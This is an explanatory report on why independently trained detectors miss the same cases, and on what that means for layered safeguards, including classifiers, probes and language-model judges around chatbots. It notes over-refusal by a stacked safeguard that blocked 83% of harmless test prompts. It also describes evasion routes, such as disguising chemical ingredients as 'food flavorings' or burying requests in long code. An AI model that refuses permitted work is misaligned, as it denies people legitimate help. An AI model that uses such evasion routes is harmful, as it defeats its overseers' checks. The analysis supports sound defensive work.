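# Correlated errors in independently trained detectors, and what they mean for layered defences

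## What detectors and layered defences are

A layered defence applies several detectors to the same case, so that one can catch what another misses. The arrangement is old in computer security, and AI companies now use it around their language models. How much it helps depends on how often the detectors miss the same cases, which can't be determined from their individual error rates alone.

When two detectors screen the same requests, the share of harmful requests that gets past both depends on how much their misses overlap. For example, if 1,000 harmful requests go through two detectors that each miss 10%, each detector misses 100. If the second detector catches 90% of the requests the first missed, the same share as it catches of the rest, 10 requests (1%) get past both. If both detectors miss the same 100 requests, all 100 (10%) get past and the second detector adds nothing. The combined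 miss rate can also fall between these figures, or below 1% if each detector is good where the other is bad. Calculating it requires knowing which requests each detector misses, not just how many.

Adding layers widens the gap between independent and correlated failure. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail a tenth of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but once in ten times if they coincide perfectly, in which case nine of the techniques are useless. Safety engineers call the layering strategy defence in depth and often picture it as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up.

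### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector is a classifier with a threshold. The classifier takes a case, such as a file, an email or a conversation, and computes a score. The score should be higher the more likely the case is to belong to the target class, which is the kind of thing the detector is meant to find. Somebody chooses the threshold, and a score above it raises an alarm, which can block the file or stop the conversation.

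A miss, or false negative, is a target case on which the detector raises no alarm. A false alarm, or false positive, is an alarm on a case outside the target class. Lowering the threshold gives fewer misses and more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

The best threshold depends heavily on how rare the target cases are. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A detector with false alarms on 1% of the harmless requests would stop about 10,000 of them to catch at most 100 harmful ones. Operators of large services therefore tend to decide first how many false alarms they can accept. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the detectors that the AI company Anthropic places around its Claude models; they set several thresholds so that a detector would stop 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection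 of real chatbot conversations. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose thresholds using a weighted sum of error rates, in which a false alarm rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss rate.

A detector's miss rate depends on its threshold, and it means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. Two detectors that use the same classifier with different thresholds work as a single layer. The one with the lower threshold catches everything the other catches, so removing the other would not change what gets through.

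### Training data, test data and novel cases

Most of the detectors relevant to this report learn from examples. Developers collect cases, label each one as belonging to the target class or not, and train a classifier by adjusting the numbers inside it until its scores fit the labels. They then test the detector on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training but usually drawn from the same source. A good result is evidence that the classifier has done more than memorise its training examples. It is much weaker evidence of how the classifier will perform on kinds of case that the source didn't include.

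A case is novel if it differs from the training examples in a way that they do not differ from one another. If the training examples include attacks on many different websites, an attack on another website is hardly novel. A much longer prompt can be. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their detectors on short requests, with attack prompts of under 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request came before, after or in the middle of large amounts of computer code. The short examples did not show how to treat a request buried in so much code.

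Developers can check for this kind of problem by holding out whole sources instead of single examples. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious requests, reports only results on datasets that were not used to train the detector.

### Malware scanners and the one-alarm rule

Antivirus software is probably the most familiar example of several detectors with one target. VirusTotal's *How it works* explains that anyone can upload a file to the website, which runs it through more than 70 antivirus scanners and shows each scanner's verdict. The verdicts often differ. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a large collection of Android apps, gives the example of a file that 34 of 72 scanners flag as malicious.

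Someone then has to decide how to treat a file that 34 of 72 scanners flag. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012), in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, set out the usual rules. A "1-out-of-N" rule requires only one alarm, while majority voting requires alarms from more than half of the scanners. A third option is a fixed threshold between these, such as two or three alarms regardless of the number of scanners. Researchers labelling a collection of files generally choose a fixed threshold, and *MH-1M* recommends four alarms.

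In the rest of this report, a layered defence, or stack, follows the one-alarm rule: every detector receives the case, and one alarm is enough to stop it. A target case gets through only if every detector misses it. The joint miss rate is the share of target cases that get through (1% or 10% in the opening example). The rule also lets any detector stop a harmless case on its own, so false alarms accumulate as the stack grows.

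Majority voting can miss threats that the one-alarm rule would stop, but it can also prevent false alarms. Suppose three scanners examine a new virus and only one recognises it. The one-alarm rule stops the virus, while a majority vote lets it in. If the three examine a harmless file and one raises an alarm by mistake, the one-alarm rule blocks the file, while a majority vote lets it through. Adding a detector, however poor, can never increase the misses under the one-alarm rule, but it can under majority voting, because a few weak detectors may outvote a good one.

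Choosing between the rules requires data on both misses and false alarms. Bishop and colleagues had data only on confirmed malware, so they could measure how many extra misses a vote causes but not how many false alarms it prevents.

### Three detectors around a language model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question and the chatbot writes an answer. Three rather different detectors might screen that answer.

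A text classifier is a separate model that developers train on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues made one by further training Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. It takes the conversation's text and returns a score.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations rather than on text. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes for every token at every layer. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the model has to compute its activations anyway, a probe adds almost no computation, which is most of its appeal.

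A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the text and written instructions on what counts as harmful, then returns a verdict. Kramár and colleagues used several Gemini models as judges, all with the same fixed instructions. A judge needs no training specific to the task. It usually answers yes or no without giving a score, so developers have to adjust its strictness by rewording the instructions instead of moving a numerical threshold.

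It is reasonable to hope that combining the three detectors will help, because detectors with different inputs may miss different cases. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to refer to chemical ingredients as "food flavorings". A classifier that receives only the answer has little evidence of the real subject, since the suspicious words are gone. A detector that also receives the user's request has the information needed to decode the answer. A probe receives the activations of the model writing the answer, which may or may not carry a trace of the real subject.

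We don't know whether layered detectors miss different inputs until somebody measures it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out that the detectors around a chatbot all operate on the same underlying model, so an input that makes this model behave unusually could mislead several of them at once. They add that two detectors that look different may still miss the same inputs.

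To save money, companies often build a cascade, in which a cheap detector's score determines whether an expensive detector runs. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a probe monitors every conversation. If the probe's score is high, the conversation goes to a text classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to determine whether to block it. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built has two thresholds. It relies on the probe alone when the probe's score is very low or very high, and sends the uncertain cases in between to a language-model judge.

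Both cascade designs can let through harmful conversations that the same two detectors would stop under the one-alarm rule. If the probe gives a harmful conversation a low enough score, the second detector never receives it, even if that detector would have raised an alarm. In return, the operator pays much less and usually gets fewer false alarms.

### Two meanings of "independent"

People who recommend layers often say that the layers should be independent, and the word covers two separate claims.

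One sense of independence concerns how detectors are made. Two detectors are independently trained if they come from separate training runs, but those runs can be very similar. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times with different random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the classifier's starting values. The 100 probes count as independently trained even though they all learned from the same examples. Detectors made by separate companies with separate data would be far more independent in this sense, but it would still describe only how they were made.

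The other claim is statistical and concerns the misses themselves. Two detectors miss cases independently if the second is equally likely to miss a target case whether or not the first missed it. In the 1% version of the opening example, the second detector misses 10 of the 100 requests that the first one missed and 90 of the 900 that the first one caught, which is one in ten of each group. In the 10% version, it misses all of the first group and none of the second.

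The first kind of independence does not guarantee the second. Long before language models, software engineers debated whether programs written by separate teams to the same specification fail independently. Magalhães Marques (2022) reviews that debate in *Using design diversity and optimal adjudication for detecting malicious web scraping* and reports general agreement that they do not, with the usual explanation that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. Antivirus scanners are connected more directly, because VirusTotal passes results on to the scanner companies, which use them to improve their products. *MalDICT* (2023), a set of malware collections with labels drawn from many scanners, accounts for such connections by counting products with known correlations as a single vote.

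Detectors trained separately can make the same errors or different ones. Suppose two detectors for phishing messages (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) learn from the same six messages in separate runs. Detector A ends up responding to links, and detector B to urgent wording.

| Case | Message | Truth | Detector A (links) | Detector B (urgency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
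| 1, training | "Account locked", with a link to use at once | phishing | alarm | alarm |
| 2, training | Link to an invoice, payable within the hour | phishing | alarm | alarm |
| 3, training | Link to a prize that expires tonight | phishing | alarm | alarm |
| 4, training | Invitation to lunch | harmless | no alarm | no alarm |
| 5, training | Minutes of a meeting | harmless | no alarm | no alarm |
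| 6, training | Thank-you note | harmless | no alarm | no alarm |
| 7, new | Text message instead of an email, with a link and a deadline | phishing | alarm | alarm |
| 8, new | Relaxed newsletter with a link to a false login page | phishing | alarm | **miss** |
| 9, new | Urgent demand to ring a number, no link | phishing | **miss** | alarm |
| 10, new | Friendly note asking for bank details by reply | phishing | **miss** | **miss** |

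Both detectors classify all six training messages correctly, and held-out messages of the same sort would not tell them apart either. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that many different classifiers fit the data equally well. On the four new messages, both detectors are right about one, they disagree on two, and both are wrong about one. The stack stops cases 7, 8 and 9 and lets case 10 through.

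The detectors' misses on these four new messages are statistically independent, because detector B misses one of the two messages that A misses and one of the two that A catches. Suppose senders start writing more friendly notes, and three messages like case 10 arrive instead of one. Detector B then misses three of the four messages that A misses, but still only one of the two that A catches. The misses are no longer independent, although neither detector has changed. Statistical independence depends on the mix of cases as well as on the detectors.

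The pattern of misses in the table comes partly from chance and partly from what the detectors have in common. Links and urgent wording always appeared together in the training messages, so accidents of each training run (the starting values, perhaps the order of the examples) determined which one a detector came to depend on. That is why A and B disagree on cases 8 and 9, where each catches the message the other misses. But both learned from the same six messages, in which every phishing message had a link and a deadline, so neither saw an example like case 10. Real detectors may also share an underlying language model or a set of labelling instructions, and some cases are hard for any detector. The joint miss rate depends on whether these shared influences outweigh the chance differences on the cases that actually arrive.

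## How much a second detector adds when misses coincide

The joint miss rate of two detectors depends only on each detector's miss rate and the extent to which their misses coincide. The usual measure of coincidence is the error correlation, φ (phi). It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two columns, one for each detector, that cover the same set of target cases and contain a 1 for every case the detector misses and a 0 for every case it catches. φ is 0 if the misses are statistically independent and 1 if the detectors miss exactly the same cases.

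### The joint miss rate

Suppose each detector's results form a column, with 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The averages of the two columns are the miss rates, p₁ and p₂. The product of the columns is 1 only for cases that both detectors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. Covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, so the joint miss rate is p₁p₂ plus the covariance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying reliability without assuming independence, proves this for any two redundant components.

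A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a column of ones and zeros with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Substituting this gives the formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed apply to the safeguards around a language model:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ · √( p₁(1−p₁) · p₂(1−p₂) )

If both detectors miss 10% of harmful requests, the square root is 0.09. The joint miss rate is 1% at φ = 0, and 0.01 + 0.036, or 4.6%, at φ = 0.4. At φ = 0.4, the first detector misses 100 of 1,000 harmful requests. The second misses 46 of those 100 and 54 of the 900 that the first catches, so its miss rate is 46% on the requests the first missed and 6% on the rest. The difference between these two rates is 0.4, which equals φ, as it does for any two detectors with equal miss rates.

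In this example, the second detector stops 54 of the 100 requests the first one missed. An independent detector would stop 90, so the correlation reduces the number stopped by 40%, again matching φ. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a positive correlation reduces the gain from a second layer but doesn't eliminate it, as long as the second layer catches some of what the first misses.

The effect looks worse if you count the requests that get through, because there are 46 instead of 10. The ratio between the actual and independent joint miss rates grows as the detectors improve. Two detectors that each miss 1% would jointly miss 0.01% if they were independent, but at φ = 0.4 they miss about 0.41%, roughly 40 times as much. With miss rates of 0.1% and the same φ, the factor is about 400. Halving both miss rates divides p₁p₂ by four but only roughly halves the part due to correlation. Multiplying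 miss rates is therefore most misleading for detectors that are individually very good.

### How large the overlap can be

The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two individual miss rates, because the better detector misses every case that both miss. It can be as low as zero unless the two miss rates add up to more than 100%. If each detector misses 60% of cases, for example, at least 20% of cases must get past both. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proves that both limits are attainable, so individual miss rates alone can't narrow the range further.

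These limits also restrict φ. With miss rates of 10%, φ can't fall below about −0.11, the value at which the detectors have no misses in common. Together they then miss nothing, even though a φ of −0.11 looks like a weak relationship.

The upper limit causes more trouble in practice. φ can reach 1 only if the miss rates are equal. If p₁ is the smaller miss rate, the largest possible value is:

largest φ = √( p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁)) )

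Suppose one detector misses 2% of target cases and a second misses 20%, including every case the first one misses. Adding the second detector catches no more target cases. Yet φ for this pair is only 0.29, lower than the 0.4 in the previous example, where the second detector caught more than half of the cases the first one missed. Someone who picked the pair with the lower φ would therefore choose the wrong one.

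One remedy is to divide φ by its largest possible value. The result is 0 at independence and 1 at complete overlap, and it can be negative. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports both φ and the corrected value for detectors that screen the actions of AI agents. For pairs of language-model judges, the correction raised the median from 0.34 to 0.70 when referrals to a human counted as catches. The corrected value is only for comparing pairs, and the formula for the joint miss rate still uses φ itself.

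### Three or more detectors

It would be convenient if the correlations between pairs settled the joint miss rate of a longer stack. They don't. Take three detectors that each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, with φ = 0.4 for every pair, so that any two of them share 46 misses. Both of the following patterns fit:

| Requests missed by | Pattern with a common core | Pattern with separate overlaps |
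|---|---|---|
| exactly one detector | 162 | 24 |
| exactly two detectors | 0 | 138 |
| all three detectors | 46 | 0 |
| no detector | 792 | 838 |

In the pattern with a common core, the same 46 requests get past all three detectors, so the third adds nothing to the first two. This could happen if those requests were very hard to detect. In the other pattern, each pair of detectors shares a different weakness. Perhaps A and B receive the same input, B and C use the same underlying model, and A and C learned from the same examples. The remaining detector then catches any request that the other two miss. With the same three values of φ, the joint miss rate can be anywhere from 0% to 4.6%.

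Checking that every pair of detectors is independent doesn't solve the problem either, because events can be independent in every pair without being independent as a group (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020, *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*). If the three detectors above had φ = 0 in every pair, each pair would share 10 misses. One request would get past all three if they were fully independent, but with only pairwise independence the number could be anything from 0 to 10.

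How precisely pairwise correlations determine the joint miss rate depends on how good the detectors are. Ramachandra and Natarajan give an exact upper limit on the chance that at least one of several pairwise independent events happens. By that limit, three pairwise independent detectors that each catch only 20% will together catch at most 52%, compared with 48.8% under full independence. Their joint miss rate must lie between 48% and 52%, which is a narrow range. For good detectors, the range is wide compared with the miss rate an operator hopes for. The same problem affects voting. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that groups with identical pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how often the majority is right.

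A set of φ values can be possible for each pair of detectors but impossible for all the detectors together. *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (2019) gives an example of three events that each have probability one half, no two of which ever happen together. Any two such events can exist, but not all three, because their probabilities would add up to 150%. Pairwise correlations collected from different test sets could therefore form a combination that no real stack can have.

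Researchers often fill the gap with a statistical model. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), on choosing which language models to combine, assumes that each model has a hidden, normally distributed number and makes an error whenever that number passes a cutoff. In the simplest version, part of the number is common to all the models and part is unique to each. This construction is called a Gaussian copula. Under this assumption, the miss rates and pairwise correlations determine every joint miss rate. For three detectors with 10% miss rates and φ = 0.4, this gives a joint miss rate of about 2.9%, so the third detector stops a little over a third of what the first two let through.

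For a model of this kind, *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that the chance of every member voting to accept never falls as the correlation rises, and that it approaches the rate for a single member. The same holds for the chance that every detector misses a case, so higher correlation never helps the stack. But the 2.9% depends on an assumption that the pairwise data can't test. When all three verdicts are recorded for each case, it is better to count the cases that all three detectors miss.

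### The beta factor

Engineers dealt with this problem in pumps, valves and generators long before it arose in AI. They call it common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components meant to back each other up. Their oldest measure of it is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2023) traces the beta factor to a 1974 model for the nuclear industry and describes 20 versions. IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems in any industry, uses one of them.

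The original model attributes a fraction β of each component's failure rate to common causes, which make all the components fail at once, and the remaining 1−β to independent failures. If two detectors with the same miss rate p worked this way, their joint miss rate would be approximately βp + ((1−β)p)². In the running example, p is 10% and the joint miss rate is 4.6%, so β is about 0.43. Of the 100 requests that each detector misses, both miss about 43 through a common cause and about 3 more by coincidence.

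β is easier to explain than φ, but it rests on a strong assumption about longer stacks. Since a common cause disables every component, a third detector can help only with the few coincidences, and the joint miss rate for three detectors would be 4.3%. The Gaussian model above gave 2.9% from the same pairwise data. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that the original beta-factor model predicts reliability well for two components but is too pessimistic for systems with more.

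Nuclear engineers have therefore mostly moved to models with several parameters. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the alpha factors that analysts of American nuclear plants use. The first alpha factor is the share of failure events in which exactly one component fails, the second is the share in which exactly two fail, and so on. The table above gives the equivalent for detectors. In the common-core pattern, 22% of the requests that get past at least one detector get past all three, compared with 0% in the other pattern. φ doesn't reflect this difference.

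Getting enough data is difficult. Ma and colleagues count only 13 common-cause failures in the American records for 2017–2020, and just two of these disabled every component in the group. Their estimates also vary with the cause. Before accounting for data on a specific component, they estimate that environmental causes such as fire or vibration are two to three times as likely as failures in general to affect several components. Where there is too little data, engineers often have experts estimate β using a checklist of questions about how similar the components are and how well the design separates them. Data are also scarce for a good stack of detectors, because it produces few joint misses.

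### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang proposes a measure that answers a more practical question: how many independent layers would do as well as this stack? Take the geometric mean of the individual miss rates (for two detectors, the square root of their product), and call it g. A stack of n independent layers that each miss a share g would have a joint miss rate of gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for n gives the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

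n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the running example this is ln(0.046) / ln(0.10), or about 1.34. The operator's two layers are equivalent to about one and a third independent layers, which is within the range Yang measured for pairs of language-model judges. A result above the actual number of layers means that the detectors all miss the same input less often than independent ones would.

Complete overlap gives a result of 1 only if the miss rates are equal. Otherwise the lowest possible value, or floor, is higher and equals ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g). Yang found floors of 1.54 to 1.73 on a set of test cases where a rule-based detector missed about half. Each result should be reported with its floor, because 1.6 could be close to the worst possible for one pair and respectable for another.

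| Miss rates | φ | Largest possible φ | Joint miss rate | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 0 | 1 | 1% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% and 10% | 0.4 | 1 | 4.6% | 1.34 | 1 |
| 1% and 1% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.41% | 1.20 | 1 |
| 2% and 20% | 0 | 0.29 | 0.4% | 2 | 1.42 |
| 2% and 20% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 2% | 1.42 | 1.42 |

The pair with complete overlap, in the bottom row, has more equivalent layers than either pair with φ = 0.4, even though its weaker detector adds nothing. The measure also doesn't show how safe a pair is. Two independent detectors that each miss half of all target cases count as two full layers but still let a quarter of those cases through. If a test produces no joint misses, the formula can give only a lower bound, which depends on the size of the test.

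### False alarms and a fixed budget

Under the one-alarm rule, a second detector also adds false alarms. For detectors with independent false alarms at rates f₁, f₂ and so on, *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) gives the combined rate as 1 − (1−f₁)(1−f₂)…. Two detectors at 1% have a combined rate of 1.99%, and ten have 9.6%. According to the same paper, each new layer catches fewer attacks than the one before because fewer are left to catch. False alarms, however, keep accumulating at nearly the same pace.

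In the earlier example, 100 of a million requests are harmful. A detector that catches 90 of them with a 1% false alarm rate raises about 111 false alarms per harmful request caught. A second detector with the same error rates and independent false alarms stops another 9,900 harmless requests. If its misses are also independent, it catches 9 of the 10 remaining harmful requests, with about 1,100 false alarms per catch. If the two detectors' misses are correlated at φ = 0.4, it catches 5 or 6, with about 1,800 false alarms per catch.

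False alarms can also coincide. When they do, the combined false alarm rate is lower than the formula for independent false alarms gives, because two alarms on one harmless request still block only one request. But a real stack can also have a higher rate than the formula gives. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the false refusal rates of individual safeguards to estimate that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts meant to test for over-refusal, but the assembled stack refused 83%. Some of their safeguards change the prompt or the model's behaviour, so later layers don't receive what they would receive on their own.

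An operator with a fixed false alarm budget has to raise the thresholds when adding a detector, so each detector misses more than it would alone. Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for harmless and harmful requests, and the average scores for the two groups are three standard deviations apart. With a threshold that gives 1% false alarms, it misses 25% of harmful requests. If the operator adds a second detector of the same quality and splits the budget equally, each detector needs a stricter threshold that gives 0.5% false alarms, and each misses 34% of harmful requests.

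| | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|
| One detector, 1% false alarms | 25% |
| Two detectors, 0.5% each, φ = 0 | 11% |
| Two detectors, 0.5% each, φ = 0.4 | 20% |
| Two detectors, 0.5% each, φ = 0.62 | 25% |
| Two detectors, 0.5% each, φ = 0.8 | 29% |

The pair beats the single detector only if φ is below about 0.62. Above that, the operator would do better to remove the second detector and lower the threshold of the first. Positive correlation alone just reduces the gain from adding a layer, but the gain can become a loss once the layer's false alarms are counted.

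The break-even point of 0.62 in this example depends on the distance between the averages, the size of the budget and the shape of the distributions. It also assumes that the two detectors almost never raise false alarms on the same request. If their false alarms have a correlation of 0.4, each detector can run at a false-alarm rate of about 0.63% without exceeding the budget, and the break-even point rises to about 0.73. If the false alarms coincide completely, both can run at 1% and the pair is never worse than one detector. The operator can also give most of the budget to one detector, which limits the possible loss but also limits what the other can catch.

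Part of the loss comes from the one-alarm rule. An operator who can see both scores can instead average them and set a single threshold on the average. If the scores vary independently within each class and the other assumptions stay the same, the averaged detector misses about 3% at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 11% for the pair under the one-alarm rule. Correlation reduces this advantage too, but if the two scores are jointly normal and equally good, the average is never worse than either score alone.

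## Why separately built detectors miss the same hard cases

The usual explanation for why separately written programs fail together is that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. This explanation comes from 1980s work on N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, a computer runs every version on each input, and a vote among the versions determines the output. Supporters hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why versions can fail together even if the teams have no contact.

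### The Eckhardt and Lee model

The model randomly draws a case x from everything that might arrive in use, and a version from the population of versions that developers might have produced for the job. θ(x) (theta) is the share of that population that fails on x. Engineers now usually call θ the difficulty function. For detectors, we can read θ(x) as the chance that a new training run with a given recipe produces a detector that misses target case x.

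Independent development means that the two versions are separate draws from the population. For any one case, the first version's result then carries no information about the second's. The joint miss rate follows in two lines:

P(both miss x) = θ(x) · θ(x) = θ(x)²

P(both miss a random case) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The last step uses the definition of variance, the average of the squares minus the square of the average. E[θ] is the miss rate of an average version, so E[θ]² is the result of multiplying miss rates, and Var(θ) is the error in that result. Var(θ) can't be negative, and it is zero only if every case that can occur is equally difficult.

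Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, not the 25% expected from independent tosses. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on the first makes it a little more likely that the 60% condition applies. In the same way, a miss by one detector is evidence that the case is hard, which raises the chance that the second detector misses it too.

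Detectors can miss the same cases even when their average miss rate is low. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a small example in which 99% of inputs cause no failures in any version of a program. An average version fails on 0.58% of inputs, and both versions in a random pair fail on 0.37%. Multiplying the average failure rate by itself, as if the failures were independent, gives about 0.0034%, which is too low by a factor of about 110.

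### An example with easy and hard cases

Suppose that 90% of target cases are easy, with θ = 0.02, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.82. For 1,000 target cases, the expected numbers are:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| One detector misses | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Two detectors both miss | 0.4 | 67.2 | 67.6 |

Each detector misses 10% of cases, and both miss 6.8%, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent. The variance of θ is 0.0576. Dividing it by 0.09, the factor in the joint miss formula at 10% miss rates, gives φ = 0.64. Misses are independent within the easy cases and within the hard ones, so the correlation comes entirely from mixing the two groups.

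For a stack of n detectors, the joint miss rate is the average of θⁿ over all cases. Three detectors together miss 5.5% of cases, and ten miss 1.4%. It takes twelve to get below the 1% that two independent detectors would achieve, because each new detector catches only 18% of the remaining hard cases.

As before, knowing φ for every pair isn't enough to determine how many cases a longer stack will miss. Suppose instead that 14.8% of the cases had θ = 0.676 and the rest had θ = 0. Each detector would still miss 10% of cases, and both detectors in any pair would still miss 6.8%, but all ten detectors would miss only 0.3%. The miss rate of a long stack depends on how hard the hardest cases are.

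Majority voting does much worse here. Three voting detectors miss 9.3% of target cases, compared with 2.8% if their misses were independent. Five miss 9.6%, and as the number grows the miss rate approaches 10%, no better than a single detector. Most detectors miss a typical hard case, so adding voters makes the wrong verdict on such a case more likely. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in one of their examples, where seven versions did better than any larger number.

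### Average pairs and particular pairs

The formula gives the average over all pairs of detectors that a recipe might produce. In the phishing example from the first section, if half of all training runs produce a detector for links and the other half a detector for urgent wording, θ is 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 on the four new messages. Detectors from two random runs would then both miss 37.5% of the messages on average, compared with 25% if their errors were independent.

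The 37.5% is an average that no actual pair matches. Two link detectors, or two urgency detectors, jointly miss half of the messages, while a link detector and an urgency detector jointly miss a quarter. Eckhardt and Lee likewise note that two particular versions of a program might never fail on the same input, even though random pairs do so more often than independence predicts. An operator who can tell which detectors respond to which feature can do better than the average by choosing a mixed pair.

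### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to developers who use different methods on purpose, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, so the same case can be hard for method A and easy for method B. The joint miss rate becomes:

E[θ_A · θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If cases that are hard for detectors built by method A tend to be easy for those built by method B, the covariance in difficulty is negative, and a detector from each method will both miss a case less often than if their errors were independent. Two detectors built by the same method can't get this benefit, because their joint failure rate depends on the variance in difficulty, which can't be negative.

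The easy-and-hard example shows how little overlap this allows. Suppose each method finds 10% of cases hard, with the same values of θ as before, but the hard cases may differ between methods.

| Share of A's hard cases that are also hard for B | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 0% | 0.36% |

Even the pair in the second row lets through about half as many cases as two detectors from a single method. But to do better than independent detectors, fewer than one in ten of A's hard cases can be hard for B. Two methods can look very different and still not come close to that. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a condition under which doing better than independence is impossible. If both difficulty functions depend only on one quality of the cases, and both rise with it, their covariance can't be negative. For example, if a request is harder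 to detect the deeper it lies in a long document, and nothing else affects either detector, the two will tend to miss the same requests, even if one copes with length far better than the other.

Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* starts from a model in which the operating environment plays the role that the case plays for a detector. If some environments are harsher than others, components of the same design, which behave similarly, fail together more often than independence predicts. Deliberately different components could in theory fail together less often. The model offers one explanation for the common-cause failures that the beta factor measures, and it doesn't require a single event that disables every component at once.

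Engineers disagree about whether forced differences are worth the drawbacks. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software in its A320 flight controls, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing reasoned that keeping the software teams apart would restrict their communication with the system engineers, which is an important defence against errors in the requirements. Such errors can end up in every version, however different the methods.

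### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a large experiment designed to test whether real programs fail together. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a possible missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with one another.

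Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

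Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, about 127 such inputs would have been expected. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson measured the gap with a z-statistic, which counts how many standard deviations a result lies above its expected value. They got 100.51, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at their 99% confidence level.

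The overlap varied too much between pairs of programs for a single average correlation to describe it. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, although less than one joint failure would be expected if the two failed independently. Another Irvine program failed on 260 inputs but shared none of those failures with any of the nine Virginia programs.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. This similarity fits the Eckhardt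 and Lee model well, although a test that rejects independence doesn't establish why the failures coincided.

Voting still helped. The average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs, and the average group of three voting programs failed on about 0.004%. Littlewood and colleagues caution that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### The criticisms and the reply

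The result drew objections from people who had been developing N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA and several of his former students. Nearly five years later, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The most general criticism was that the programs were developed casually in a classroom, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, and that programs had to pass the 200 tests to enter the experiment, in addition to the students' own testing. More importantly, the critics had no measurements showing that better development makes failures independent.

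The critics did have evidence from a later UCLA study, in which the 82 faults that developers removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. But two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, so counting identical faults doesn't measure how often failures coincide. Knight and Leveson also found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence.

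The critics also argued that the interceptor program was too small a task to leave much room for programs to differ. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 for the UCLA study. Knight and Leveson answered that their specification was short because it described only what the program should do. The UCLA specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which pushes programmers towards the same design. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that both tasks were small by the standards of industrial software.

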